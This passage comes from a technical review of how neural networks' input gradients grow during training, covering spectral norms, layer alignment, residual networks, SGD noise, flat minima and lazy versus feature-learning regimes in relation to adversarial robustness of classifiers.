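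The noise assumption weakens the result for clean datasets. If the best classifier has a 1% error rate, $\epsilon$ can be at most 0.01, and the first term is at least $300K\sqrt{cp/(nd)}$. With $p = n$, $c = 1$ and $d = 3072$, this lower bound is $5.4K$, which exceeds the norm of the input unless $K$ is small.

Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, to at least 99% training accuracy. They estimated the distance to the boundary by attacking each image with increasingly large changes. The average distance rose with width, as predicted, and then levelled off. Test accuracy rose in a similar way, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of size on stability from its effect on how well the network learned the task.

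### Where the slope has to be

Both the two-point bound and the original law apply to the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, which may be far from any data. Suppose a network's output is constant near each of two training inputs and changes only in the middle tenth of the line between them. The slope there is ten times the average over the whole line, while the gradient at both inputs is zero. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* describes the extreme case, in which the output jumps halfway between two points. The slope at the jump is infinite, but the decision boundary is as far from both points as possible.

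Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can also fit all the training data while its expected squared gradient is exponentially small. Narrow bumps around the training examples do this, because almost no new input lands on the side of a bump. A smooth bump is also flat at its top, so the gradient at the training example is zero.

Trained networks can be steeper than their outputs at the training examples require. At epoch 50,000 of Khromov and Singh's MNIST1D run, the largest gradient at a training example was 2.2 times the steepest slope between any two examples. Another function with the same output at every example could in principle have had a Lipschitz constant close to that slope. The remaining factor of 2.2 depends on how the network's weights shape the function between and around the examples.

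## How do larger weights and aligned layers enlarge the input gradient?

The input gradient of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices with some rows set to zero. This product can grow because individual matrices amplify more strongly, or because successive layers align, meaning that each layer most amplifies the direction in which the previous layer's output is largest. The two causes depend on each other, since in a wide network, increasing one matrix's spectral norm barely changes the gradient unless the neighbouring layers align with that matrix.

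### The gradient as a product

For a network with one output and weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla f(x)^\top = W_L D_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots D_1 W_1 .$$

Each $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix, or mask, with a 1 for every ReLU that is active at $x$ and a 0 for every inactive one. The masks change only when a unit switches on or off. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (Haas, Gatine and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose masks never change, which makes the whole network a product of matrices.

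The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as $W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$, with $s_1 \geq s_2 \geq \dots$, where $s_1$ is the spectral norm. The layer multiplies the part of its input along $v_i$ by $s_i$ and outputs it along $u_i$. Two successive layers can therefore amplify an input by the product of their spectral norms only if the first layer's top output direction $u_1$ coincides with the second layer's top input direction $v_1$. The overlap between two random directions in $n$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.03 for a layer of 1,000 units.

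### Six layers with constant spectral norms

Suppose a network has six square linear layers of width $n$ with independent normal weights of variance $1/n$, followed by a readout vector of length 1 that produces the scalar output. Each random layer preserves the length of a typical vector, so the input gradient has a length of about 1. But each layer's spectral norm is about 2. Luo gives the general formula, in which the largest singular value of an $m \times n$ matrix whose entries have standard deviation $s$ is close to $(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n})\,s$.

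If we rotate each layer's output so that its top direction lines up with the next layer's top input direction, and the last layer's with the readout, the gradient's length becomes $2^6 = 64$, although the singular values haven't changed. The norm of a product can't exceed the product of the norms, so alignment alone can't make the gradient any longer.

These rotations need only small changes to the weights. Each one turns a single direction by about 90 degrees, which changes the weight matrix by about 3.2 in Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The matrix has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{n}$, about 32 for $n = 1{,}000$, so each layer's weights change by about 10%.

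Partial alignment enlarges the gradient much less. If all six overlaps equal $a$, the path through the top directions contributes $(2a)^6$, which is 34 for $a = 0.9$, 7.5 for $a = 0.7$ and 1 for $a = 0.5$.

If the directions stay random, doubling the largest singular value of one layer from 2 to 4 enlarges the gradient by only 0.6%. A typical incoming vector has only a thousandth of its squared length along that direction, so its squared gain rises from 1 to about 1.012. Multiplying all the weights of all six layers by $\sqrt{2}$ instead enlarges the gradient by a factor of 8, because it raises every singular value.

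With ReLU masks, a He variance of $2/n$ and half the units active, the part of a hidden layer's matrix that connects active units still has a spectral norm of about 2. Training can also change which units are active. If every unit became active, a random layer would multiply the length of a typical vector by $\sqrt{2}$, which is again a factor of 8 over six layers.

### Dividing the measured growth between the two routes

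The networks that Khromov and Singh trained on MNIST1D let us roughly separate the effect of larger weights from that of aligned layers. The largest gradient grew about as much as the product of spectral norms at width 256, and four times as much as that product at width 65,536. Assuming PyTorch's default initialisation, the formula for the largest singular value gives an initial product of about 1.4 in the narrower network and 14 in the wider one. Both networks start with a Jacobian norm of about 0.35.

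The gradient in the narrower network therefore started a factor of 4 below its bound and ended about as far below it, so larger spectral norms can account for all its growth. In the wider network, the gap between the gradient and its bound shrank from about 40-fold to 10-fold. The gradient's 40-fold growth therefore splits into a factor of 10 from spectral norms and a factor of 4 from better alignment, including any change in the masks. Alignment could improve more in the wider network because its first layer maps 40 numbers to 65,536 units. The second layer's random weights mostly respond to activity patterns that no input can produce, and training can correct this.

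Alignment can also get worse. In the last 30 epochs of Khromov and Singh's ResNet-50 runs, the ratio of the largest gradient to its bound, the product of the norms, fell about 16-fold because the product grew much faster than the gradient.

### Why large singular values grow faster

Researchers can solve the growth of singular values exactly in some deep linear networks. Haas and colleagues trace this work to Saxe and colleagues (2014), and extend a later version of it to networks with fixed masks. Suppose the layers start out balanced, meaning that $M_{\ell+1}^\top M_{\ell+1} = M_\ell M_\ell^\top$ for the masked matrices $M_\ell = D_\ell W_\ell D_{\ell-1}$. Under gradient flow, each singular value $s_k$ of the whole network then obeys

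$$\frac{ds_k}{dt} = L\, s_k^{\,2 - 2/L}\, g_k ,$$

where $g_k$ is the rate at which the loss falls as $s_k$ increases.

The exponent $2-2/L$ can be derived from a chain of $L$ equal factors $w$, whose output per unit of input is $s = w^L$. A small change in one factor changes $s$ by $w^{L-1}$ times as much, so gradient flow moves each factor at the rate $g\,w^{L-1}$, where $g$ is the rate at which the loss falls as $s$ increases. Together, the $L$ factors change $s$ at the rate $L\,g\,w^{2L-2} = L\,g\,s^{2-2/L}$.

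With one layer, the exponent is zero, and a singular value's size does not affect how fast it grows. With six layers, the exponent is 5/3, so a singular value ten times larger than another grows about 46 times as fast if the loss has the same derivative with respect to both. Singular values that start small barely change for a long time and then rise quickly, which is why the loss in these networks often plateaus before dropping.

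Depth determines which directions grow first, but not necessarily how far they grow. Under squared error, $g_k$ reaches zero once the network's response in direction $k$ matches the data. The law also assumes that the layers are aligned, because balanced layers share their singular vectors. But random initial weights are not balanced, and the masks in real networks change during training.

Haas and colleagues try to avoid the balance assumption. They prove that in a deep product of random masked matrices, $\tfrac{1}{L}\ln s_i$ tends to a constant $\gamma_i$, with $\gamma_1 > \gamma_2 > \dots$, so depth alone spreads the singular values apart. The effect is weak in wide networks. With 64 units per layer, half of them active, their formula gives $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2 \approx 0.016$, so in the limit each extra layer lowers the ratio $s_2/s_1$ by about 1.6%. The leading singular values separated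 much more visibly when the researchers trained a network of ten such layers on a synthetic task.

They also prove that a large enough separation makes the singular vectors of successive partial products agree. If $s_1$ dominates the product of the first few layers, adding another layer hardly changes the input direction to which the product responds most. This fixes the direction of the input gradient but does not make the next layer amplify more strongly. Overlap between one layer's output direction and the next layer's input direction enlarges the gradient, and this result does not explain that overlap.

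### How noise raises spectral norms

Real training uses small random batches of examples, so each update contains noise. In the model by Luo and colleagues, this noise is normally distributed, and the product $K$ of the layers' spectral norms has the expected value

$$E[K(t)] = K(0)\, \exp \int_0^t \big(\mu(s) + \kappa(s)\big)\, ds .$$

The drift $\mu$ comes from the average update. A small change $\Delta W$ alters a layer's spectral norm by $u_1^\top \Delta W\, v_1$, so $\mu$ is positive when the average update strengthens the layers' top directions.

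The other term, $\kappa$, comes from the noise and is never negative. For example, adding $\varepsilon$ to one diagonal entry of the 2×2 identity matrix and subtracting it from the other raises the spectral norm from 1 to $1 + \varepsilon$, whichever entry receives the increase. Noise with mean zero therefore raises the norm on average. The effect is largest when the top singular values are close together. *From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar effect for the whole spectrum: under SGD, the squared singular values of a weight matrix behave like randomly moving particles that repel each other.

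Luo and colleagues assume that the noise in different layers is uncorrelated and that no two singular values of a layer are equal. Their bound also leaves out skip connections. They tested the model on a convolutional network with five weight layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with several kinds of regularisation. The calculated product closely followed the measured one. But the calculation uses gradients recorded throughout the same training run, so this result confirms that the three terms (drift, noise-driven growth and random fluctuation) add up correctly but does not show that the model can forecast growth from the initial weights.

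In a longer run of 1,766 epochs, the noise term was typically about ten times smaller than the drift, but it persisted after the network had fitted 99.996% of the training images. Luo argues that growth is unbounded near convergence because the drift vanishes while $\kappa$ stays positive. But unbounded growth requires the noise to fade slowly enough. In a network that fits every example exactly, the noise vanishes along with the loss, and growth at a positive but shrinking rate can add up to a finite amount. Luo's network had not reached that point, since its training loss was still about 0.01.

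The model's results for random labels seem to contradict measured gradients. When Luo trained a fully connected network on MNIST, the product of norms fell steadily as the share of random labels increased. Khromov and Singh found that shuffling the labels increased the largest gradient, as long as the network could fit them. Training time may explain the difference. The contributions of conflicting labels partly cancel in the average update, which slows the growth of the weights early on. A network that goes on to memorise those labels needs steep slopes to do so.

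### Why gradient descent aligns layers

In deep linear networks, alignment follows from a conservation law. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, consider data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, and losses that always fall as the margin grows. The loss depends on two neighbouring layers only through their product $W_{k+1}W_k$. Gradient flow therefore changes $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ and $W_k W_k^\top$ at the same rate, and the difference

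$$W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1} - W_k W_k^\top$$

keeps its initial value throughout training.

This difference stays fixed as the weights grow without limit, so it becomes negligible relative to them, and the two matrices in it become nearly proportional to each other. The eigenvectors of $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ are the input directions of layer $k+1$, and those of $W_k W_k^\top$ are the output directions of layer $k$, so these directions align. The last layer is a single row, so it has only one singular direction. Applying the same argument backwards from the last layer shows that every layer tends towards a matrix with one dominant singular value.

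Ji and Telgarsky also bound the overlap at any moment during training:

$$\langle v_{k+1}, u_k \rangle^2 \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{D + \|W_{k+1}(0)\|_2^2 + \|W_k(0)\|_2^2}{\|W_{k+1}\|_2^2} ,$$

where $u_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ are the top output direction of layer $k$ and the top input direction of layer $k+1$, and $D$ depends only on the initial weights. In the six-layer example with $n = 1{,}000$, $D$ is about 1,000. The bound is therefore empty until a layer's spectral norm exceeds about 32, which is 16 times its initial value. Six such layers in perfect alignment would have a gain of about $10^9$. Alignment in a wide network with ordinary initial weights must begin long before this theorem can guarantee it, or it plays little part in practice. Smaller initial weights reduce $D$, so alignment needs less growth to take hold.

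Ji and Telgarsky looked for the same effect in AlexNet, a convolutional ReLU network, on CIFAR-10. In its last three layers, the ratio of spectral norm to Frobenius norm rose well above its smallest possible value. They call this a reduced form of the alignment in linear networks. However, the ratio measures how much one direction dominates within a layer, not whether that direction matches the top direction of the next layer.

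Weight decay, which penalises large weights, can both hold down spectral norms and strengthen alignment. An unaligned layer has large singular values in directions that the following layers barely pass on, so these values increase the penalty but contribute little to the output. Aligned layers with one strong direction each produce a given output with the smallest weights.

### Residual networks

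In a residual network, the gradient is a product of factors $I + J_i$, where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the $i$-th residual branch and the identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection. If the branches act on unrelated directions, most of the gradient passes through the skip connections unchanged. With 16 branches of width 512, each with random directions and one nonzero singular value of 0.5, the largest gain would stay below 2. The gain is $1.5^{16}$, about 657, if every branch instead maps the same direction to itself, scaled by 0.5.

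Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, found this kind of alignment in trained networks. They trained fully connected and convolutional residual networks with 8 or 16 blocks on five image datasets, then computed the singular vectors of the branch Jacobians at individual images. After training, but not before, the top input and output directions of the branches agreed with each other and across blocks. There were at most as many shared directions as classes. They used unusually strong weight decay, which they report strengthens the alignment.

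The branches were not equally strong. At training images, the top singular value of the $i$-th branch was close to $1/i$ from the point in the network where the alignment began. With values of exactly $1/i$ in 16 aligned blocks, the gain would be

$$\prod_{i=1}^{16}\left(1 + \frac{1}{i}\right) = 17,$$

which grows linearly with depth. Li and Papyan report in a footnote that growth becomes exponential at the decision boundary, where the logits are close to zero. They also analysed a simplified problem in which training chooses the Jacobians directly, subject to weight decay. It has an optimal solution with aligned branches of equal strength, which again gives exponential growth. In such networks, the gradient at a training image can be much smaller than the gradient at the nearest point of the boundary.

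When Li and Papyan removed the skip connections, the alignment disappeared. This does not contradict Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, because the two papers use different senses of alignment. In a network without skip connections, the product is large when each layer's output direction matches the next layer's input direction, and these directions can differ from one layer to the next. Li and Papyan tested whether all the blocks share the same directions, and such a network could fail this test even if it were fully aligned in Ji and Telgarsky's sense.

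Engineers can limit growth in residual networks by dividing each branch by the number of blocks $L$. If each branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most $c$ before the division, the gain is at most $(1 + c/L)^L$ even with perfect alignment, and this bound is less than $e^c$ at any depth. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combines this scaling with an optimiser that keeps each weight matrix within a fixed norm. The paper uses the scaling so that a learning rate tuned on a shallow network also works for a deeper one.

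### Language models that fail during training

Larger weights and aligned layers appear together in language models whose training breaks down. In *MSign*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer with 5 million parameters under settings that reliably made its weight gradients explode. They tracked the stable rank of its weight matrices, defined as $\|W\|_F^2 / \|W\|_2^2$, where $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm and $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm. A low stable rank means a few directions dominate. At a fixed Frobenius norm, a fourfold fall in stable rank doubles the spectral norm.

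Stable rank in the early layers dropped sharply around step 20,000, before the explosion, and the overlap between the top directions of neighbouring layers rose. Ren and colleagues combine the two in a lower bound. If each of $L$ layer Jacobians has a spectral norm of at least $M$, and each overlap is at least $a$, their theorem states that

$$\|J_{\text{total}}\|_2 \;\geq\; \frac{(aM)^L}{a} .$$

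This is correct for two layers but can fail for three. Suppose the middle layer stretches one direction by $M$ and stretches a perpendicular direction by almost as much while reversing its sign. If the first layer sends its entire output halfway between these directions, and the third layer responds only to that same diagonal, both overlaps are 0.71. The two contributions nearly cancel, so the product is close to zero, while the formula gives at least $M^3/2$. For three layers, a valid lower bound is

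$$M^2\big(a^2 M - (1-a^2)\,s\big),$$

where $s$ is the middle layer's second singular value. The original formula is therefore a good approximation when one direction dominates each layer and the overlaps are high. The falling stable rank that Ren and colleagues observed moves a network towards this condition, and in their experiment the formula closely tracked the growth of the weight gradients.

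The proposed remedy, the MSign optimiser, provides evidence that these changes cause the failure. It periodically sets all the nonzero singular values of a weight matrix equal, typically every 100 steps, and then restores the matrix's original Frobenius norm. This prevented the failures in four models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters. Applying it only to the attention layers was enough, but applying it only to the feed-forward layers was not. These results do not separate the effects of larger weights and layer alignment, because MSign lowers the spectral norm and also removes the dominant direction that could align with the next layer. The experiments also concern weight gradients in failing runs, so they do not show how much input gradients grow in a successful language model.

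### Why flat minima limit the input gradient

A large input gradient requires the output to be sensitive to the first layer's weights as well, and this can make training unstable. The first layer computes $z = W_1 x$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $z$. Then

$$\nabla_x f = W_1^\top g, \qquad \nabla_{W_1} f = g\,x^\top .$$

The matrix $g\,x^\top$ has a Frobenius norm of $\|g\|\,\|x\|$, and $W_1^\top$ can lengthen $g$ by at most $\|W_1\|_2$. Therefore

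$$\|\nabla_x f\| \;\leq\; \frac{\|W_1\|_2 \, \|\nabla_{W_1} f\|_F}{\|x\|} .$$

If an image has norm 55 and the first layer has spectral norm 2, an input gradient of norm 1 requires a weight gradient of norm at least 27.5. If the input gradient's norm grows to 66 and the first layer's norm stays at 2, the weight gradient's norm must be at least 1,815.

Weight gradients determine the curvature of the loss. Suppose a network fits $N$ examples exactly under the squared error $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian, is then the average of $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i)^\top$, where $\theta$ is the vector of all weights. Its trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions, is the mean squared length of these gradients. Combining this with the inequality above gives

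$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \|x_i\|^2\, \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \;\leq\; \|W_1\|_2^2\; \mathrm{tr}(H) .$$

A flat minimum (one with low curvature) therefore has small input gradients on the training data unless the first layer's norm is large. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this link between inputs and first-layer weights to explain why flat minima give smooth functions. In *Why Neural Networks Find Simple Solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) connected flatness to the average squared Jacobian norm.

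Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$ in some direction, because each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by $1 - \eta\lambda$, and the distance grows. With $N$ examples, the trace is at most $N$ times the largest curvature, so at a minimum where gradient descent can settle it is at most $2N/\eta$. For 50,000 images of norm 55, a learning rate of 0.001 and a first-layer norm of 2, this limits the typical input gradient to about 364.

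Small batches can make the limit much tighter. If each step uses one random training example, and all the weight gradients have the same length, the expected squared distance from the minimum shrinks only if $\eta\,\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2 < 2$. In the same worked example, this limits the input gradient to about 1.6. Larger learning rates lower both limits.

Under cross-entropy, this counter-pressure weakens as the network becomes more confident. With two classes, each example's contribution to the curvature is multiplied by $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the correct class. At $q = 0.999$ this factor is about 0.001, so the same curvature allows an input gradient about 32 times longer than it would without the factor. Squared error lacks this factor, so its gradients should stay smaller. Khromov and Singh found them only marginally smaller, which suggests that something other than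 the stability limit stopped gradient growth in their small networks.

The same relation links growing Jacobians to rising curvature. The largest curvature of the loss often increases during training, a pattern called progressive sharpening. MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On Progressive Sharpening, Flat Minima and Generalisation*, tie this pattern to growth of the network's input-output Jacobian. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* also connects weight gradients to input gradients near a minimum, and identifies the curvature of the loss and the distance of the weights from their initial values as important factors. Soleymani and colleagues prove that, with normalisation layers, sensitivity to the weights, like sensitivity to the input, can grow exponentially with depth.

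Curvature is still an imperfect measure of the input gradient, because the inequality gives a bound in only one direction. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function and its input gradient unchanged. But the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights becomes 10 times smaller, and its contribution to the trace of the Hessian becomes 100 times smaller. Sharpness can also rise while the input gradient stays the same if the output becomes more sensitive to the weights of later layers.

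## What difference does it make whether training changes the network's features?

In lazy training, a wide network fits its labels while each weight moves so little that the network still behaves like its linearisation around the initial weights. In feature learning, training substantially changes the patterns that the hidden units respond to. The input gradient can grow in both cases. But in very wide networks, the output scaling that leads to feature learning also makes the initial gradient much smaller, so the gradient can grow by a far larger factor and still end up smaller than in lazy training.

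### How the output scale determines the growth factor

Take a network with $n$ hidden ReLU units,

$$f(x) = s \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x),$$

where the $a_i$ are fixed random signs, the $w_i$ start as random vectors of length about 1, and $s$ is the output scale. The number of inputs stays fixed while $n$ grows. At any input $x$, about half the units are active, and the gradient is $s$ times the sum of $a_i w_i$ over those units. Before training, the random signs make most of this sum cancel, which leaves a length of about $s\sqrt{n/2}$. That is 0.7 for $s = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $0.7/\sqrt{n}$ for $s = 1/n$.

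The changes that training makes do not cancel. To raise the output at $x$, gradient descent moves each active $w_i$ in the direction $a_i x$. If every active unit moves a distance $r$, the changes in the gradient all point along $x$ and add up to a length of $s\,r\,n/2$. The output rises by $\|x\|$ times as much. A change of $\Delta f$ in the output therefore comes with a change of $\Delta f/\|x\|$ in the gradient, whatever the width and the output scale, and each unit has to move

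$$r = \frac{2\,\Delta f}{s\,n\,\|x\|} .$$

With $s = 1/\sqrt{n}$, this distance shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the $n$ movements together still change the gradient by an amount of order one. About $\sqrt{n}$ units also switch on or off. Each contributes about $1/\sqrt{n}$ to the gradient, so their total effect is at most of order one too.

With $s = 1/n$, the distance $r$ does not shrink with width, and the activations change by about their initial size. The gradient starts near $1/\sqrt{n}$ but has to reach a size independent of $n$, because the slope between two differently labelled examples depends only on the examples and the margin.

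| Output scale | Gradient before training | Movement of each unit | Change in the gradient | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{n}$ | order 1 | order $1/\sqrt{n}$ | order 1 | order 1 |
| $1/n$ | order $1/\sqrt{n}$ | order 1 | order 1 | order $\sqrt{n}$, or about 64 for $n = 4{,}096$ |

A gradient can grow by a large factor during training and still end up small. Suppose the labels require a learned slope of only 0.1, in a direction perpendicular to the initial gradient, and $n = 4{,}096$. With $s = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the gradient barely grows, from 0.707 to 0.714. With $s = 1/n$, it grows ninefold, from 0.011 to 0.101, but its final size is only a seventh of that with $s = 1/\sqrt{n}$.

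Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) compare the two kinds of training in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*. They trained ReLU networks with 512 inputs to imitate a target made of two ReLU units, using a smaller and a larger output scale, until the training loss was below 0.001 in both cases. The hidden units moved away from their starting points and lined up with the target's two units at the smaller scale, but stayed close to where they began at the larger one.

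### One-step attacks on lazily trained networks

Since lazy training keeps the weights near their random starting values, some of the proofs for random weights still apply. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extended the one-step attack of Bubeck and colleagues to trained networks with one hidden layer and output scale $1/\sqrt{n}$. In that paper, inputs have length 1 and initial weight vectors have length about $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. The gradient's length therefore starts at about $\sqrt{d/2}$ instead of order one, but this convention does not affect distances relative to the length of the input.

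If training moves each unit's weight vector by at most $C_0/\sqrt{n}$, where $C_0$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$ or $d$, then with high probability over the initial weights, a single step along the gradient changes the label. The step's length is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. The proof bounds the same three quantities as Bubeck and colleagues' proof for random weights.

- **The output.** The moved weights can change it by at most $C_0$, because each of the $n$ units contributes at most $C_0/\sqrt{n}$ times the output scale. The output therefore stays below a constant.
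- **The gradient.** The moved weights can change it by at most $C_0$ as well. At most about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ units can switch on or off, and the effect of these switches is small compared with $\sqrt{d}$. The gradient's length therefore stays above $\sqrt{d}/4$.
- **The change in the gradient along the step.** This is also small compared with $\sqrt{d}$.

The result holds simultaneously for all weights within the permitted distance. Only the initial weights have to be independent of the input, so the theorem covers training examples and any training method, including adversarial training. As a corollary, for any distribution of inputs of length 1, attacks of this size (up to logarithmic factors) succeed on at least 90% of inputs.

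But the same bounds imply that the gradients of these networks hardly grow. With $d = 784$ and $C_0 = 10$, the gradient starts at about 20 and the change in the weights can add at most 10. For the gradient to grow 60-fold, $C_0$ would have to exceed 1,000, if we ignore the units that switch. The theorem also covers networks with much larger gradients if they are rescaled copies of lazily trained ones, since rescaling does not affect the predictions.

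The theorem also requires the width to be between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. For $d = 784$, the lower limit is about 9 million, while the exponential is about 140. If the constant is 1, both conditions can hold only when $d$ is above about 3 million.

Wang and colleagues trained networks with widths of 1,000 to 100,000 to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in images of 25 to 784 pixels. They stopped training as soon as any unit moved further than $C_0/\sqrt{n}$, with $C_0$ between 10 and 40. All the networks had a test error below 1%. The gradient grew roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, and the smallest successful step, relative to the input's length, shrank as $1/\sqrt{d}$. When they allowed more movement, the gradient became longer, but the attacker also needed a larger step.

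A second experiment used adversarial training and limited how far each unit could move from its starting point. At a width of 1,000 and a limit of $10/\sqrt{n}$, robust accuracy collapsed once the attack exceeded about $5/\sqrt{d}$. With 784 pixels and an attack of size 0.2, robust accuracy was close to zero when the limit was small, but networks became completely robust to the attack when the limit was slightly above $25/\sqrt{n}$.

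Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness may require going beyond lazy training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) likewise takes their theorem to imply that robustness and lazy training may be incompatible in general. However, a limit of $25/\sqrt{n}$ still shrinks as the network gets wider. The weighted sum that a hidden unit receives has a typical size of 1, and movement within this limit can change it by up to 0.79 at a width of 1,000, but by only 0.08 at a width of 100,000. If the threshold stays at $25/\sqrt{n}$, very wide networks can become robust with almost unchanged features. The value 25 is also close to $\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{784} = 28$. Once $C_0$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$, the permitted change in the output is as large as the gradient, and the proof no longer shows that the decision boundary is nearby. The experiment may therefore show that the units must move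 further as $d$ grows, not that the features must change.

### What survives of the initial gradient

A linear model shows how part of the random initial gradient can remain after training. If $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the input gradient is $w$, and every training step changes $w$ by a linear combination of the training examples. The part of $w$ perpendicular to all of them therefore keeps its initial value. With 3,072 inputs, 1,000 examples and an initial gradient of length 1, that part has a length of about $\sqrt{1 - 1000/3072} = 0.82$. It does not affect the output at any training example, and so does not affect the loss, but an attacker can still exploit it.

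*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) examines the same question with unlimited training data. It measures non-robustness by the mean squared length of the input gradient over normally distributed inputs. The target is the quadratic function $x^\top B x - \mathrm{tr}(B)$. The hidden units have quadratic activations, and the width grows in proportion to $d$. In the paper's lazy model, the trained function is the initial function plus a correction linear in the weight changes.

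Their theorem shows that this trained function has the same test error as if the initial function were absent, but that its mean squared gradient is larger by exactly the mean squared gradient of the initial network. The extra term is about $1/\|B\|_F^2$ times the target's own mean squared gradient, so the initial weights would double the measure when $\|B\|_F = 1$.

These statements contradict each other when the network is at least as wide as the input. Every function in the model has the form $x^\top M x$ minus a constant. With the best constant, its squared error is $2\|M-B\|_F^2$ and its mean squared gradient is $4\|M\|_F^2$. The error tends to zero at these widths, so $M$ tends to $B$ and the gradients must match the target's. The larger value in the theorem is the mean squared gradient of the correction alone, which must both cancel the initial function and fit the target. Dohmatob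 and Bietti report simulations that agree with the theorem, so they may also have measured the correction's gradient.

A lazily trained network therefore keeps its initial gradient only where training doesn't correct it. Training leaves parts of the gradient uncorrected when there are too few examples to constrain every direction, as in the linear model, or when it stops early.

Dohmatob and Bietti also analyse networks whose hidden weights can change freely during training. Under stochastic gradient descent, the matrix $M$ then converges to the best approximation of $B$ whose rank is at most the width. If the width is at least $d$, the final gradient equals the target's and does not depend on the initial weights. A narrower network has a smaller gradient but a larger error. The gradient measure divided by its value for the target, plus the error divided by its value for a constant prediction,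 equals 1. If the network has half as many hidden units as inputs and the eigenvalues of $B$ are all equal, both ratios are 0.5.

### How one gradient step concentrates the gradient

Feature learning also changes the gradient's direction, and this begins with the first step. Ba and colleagues studied that step under squared error, for networks whose output scale is effectively $1/n$. They let the width, the number of inputs and the number of examples $N$ grow in proportion, and trained only the hidden layer. The update to the hidden weights is then almost a matrix of rank one, proportional to

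$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i\right) a^\top ,$$

where $a$ is the vector of output weights, with a length of about 1. All the hidden units move along the same input direction, the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, and each moves in proportion to its own output weight.

The output layer multiplies each unit's movement by the same weight $a_i$ again, so the contributions to the input gradient all have the same sign. With learning rate $\eta$, they add a vector whose length is of order $\eta/\sqrt{n}$ to a gradient whose length starts near $1/\sqrt{n}$. A constant $\eta$ therefore changes the gradient by a constant factor. If $\eta$ is of order $\sqrt{n}$, a single step raises the gradient to order one, which accounts for all of the $\sqrt{n}$ growth.

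Ba and colleagues found that the step must exceed a threshold strength to noticeably change the largest singular value of the weight matrix. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the step, which is proportional to the learning rate, and assume many more examples than inputs and as many hidden units as inputs. For $\theta < 1$, the largest singular value stays at 2, its value for a random matrix, and the corresponding direction is unrelated to the target. For $\theta = 2$, it rises to 2.5, and its direction has a squared overlap of 0.75 with the linear part of the target. The other singular values hardly change, so the matrix still looks random except in one learned direction.

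The learning rate also determines how useful the new features are. Ba and colleagues fitted a new output layer to them by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. After a step with constant $\eta$, the resulting model could not outperform the best linear function of the input, but with $\eta$ of order $\sqrt{n}$ it could for some targets.

In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) extended this analysis to many layers, but without nonlinear activations. For each layer, they computed the matrix of inner products between the hidden representations of the training examples. One training step adds a rank-one term to this matrix that reflects the labels. The term's strength in layer $\ell$ is proportional to $\eta^2\,\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)/6$, which gives relative strengths of 1, 5, 14 and 30 in the first four layers.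 Deeper layers change more because changes in all the earlier layers carry through to them.

Bhandarkar and Hanin then applied ridge regression to the representations before and after the step. With the same penalty, the prediction function after the step is the earlier one multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This scales the input gradient by the same constant, so adversarial distances don't change if the label is the sign of the output. The step reduces the prediction error only when the inputs vary strongly along a direction related to the target. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, it never improves on ridge regression with the best penalty.

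### How small weight changes can alter the features

A deep network's features can change completely even if its weights move only slightly overall. After a single training example, the update to a layer is $-\eta\, g\, h^\top$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. This update multiplies the length of $h$ by its spectral norm, which is the most it can stretch any vector. For example, a square layer of width $n = 4{,}096$ with random weights of variance $1/n$ has a Frobenius norm of about 64. A rank-one update with a spectral norm of 1 also has a Frobenius norm of 1, or 1.6% of the layer's, but it changes the layer's output for $h$ by a vector about as long as the original output.

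Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, used this observation to work out how to scale a network so that its features change substantially at any width. Both the weight matrix and its update should have a spectral norm of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of outputs of the layer}}{\text{number of inputs of the layer}}} .$$

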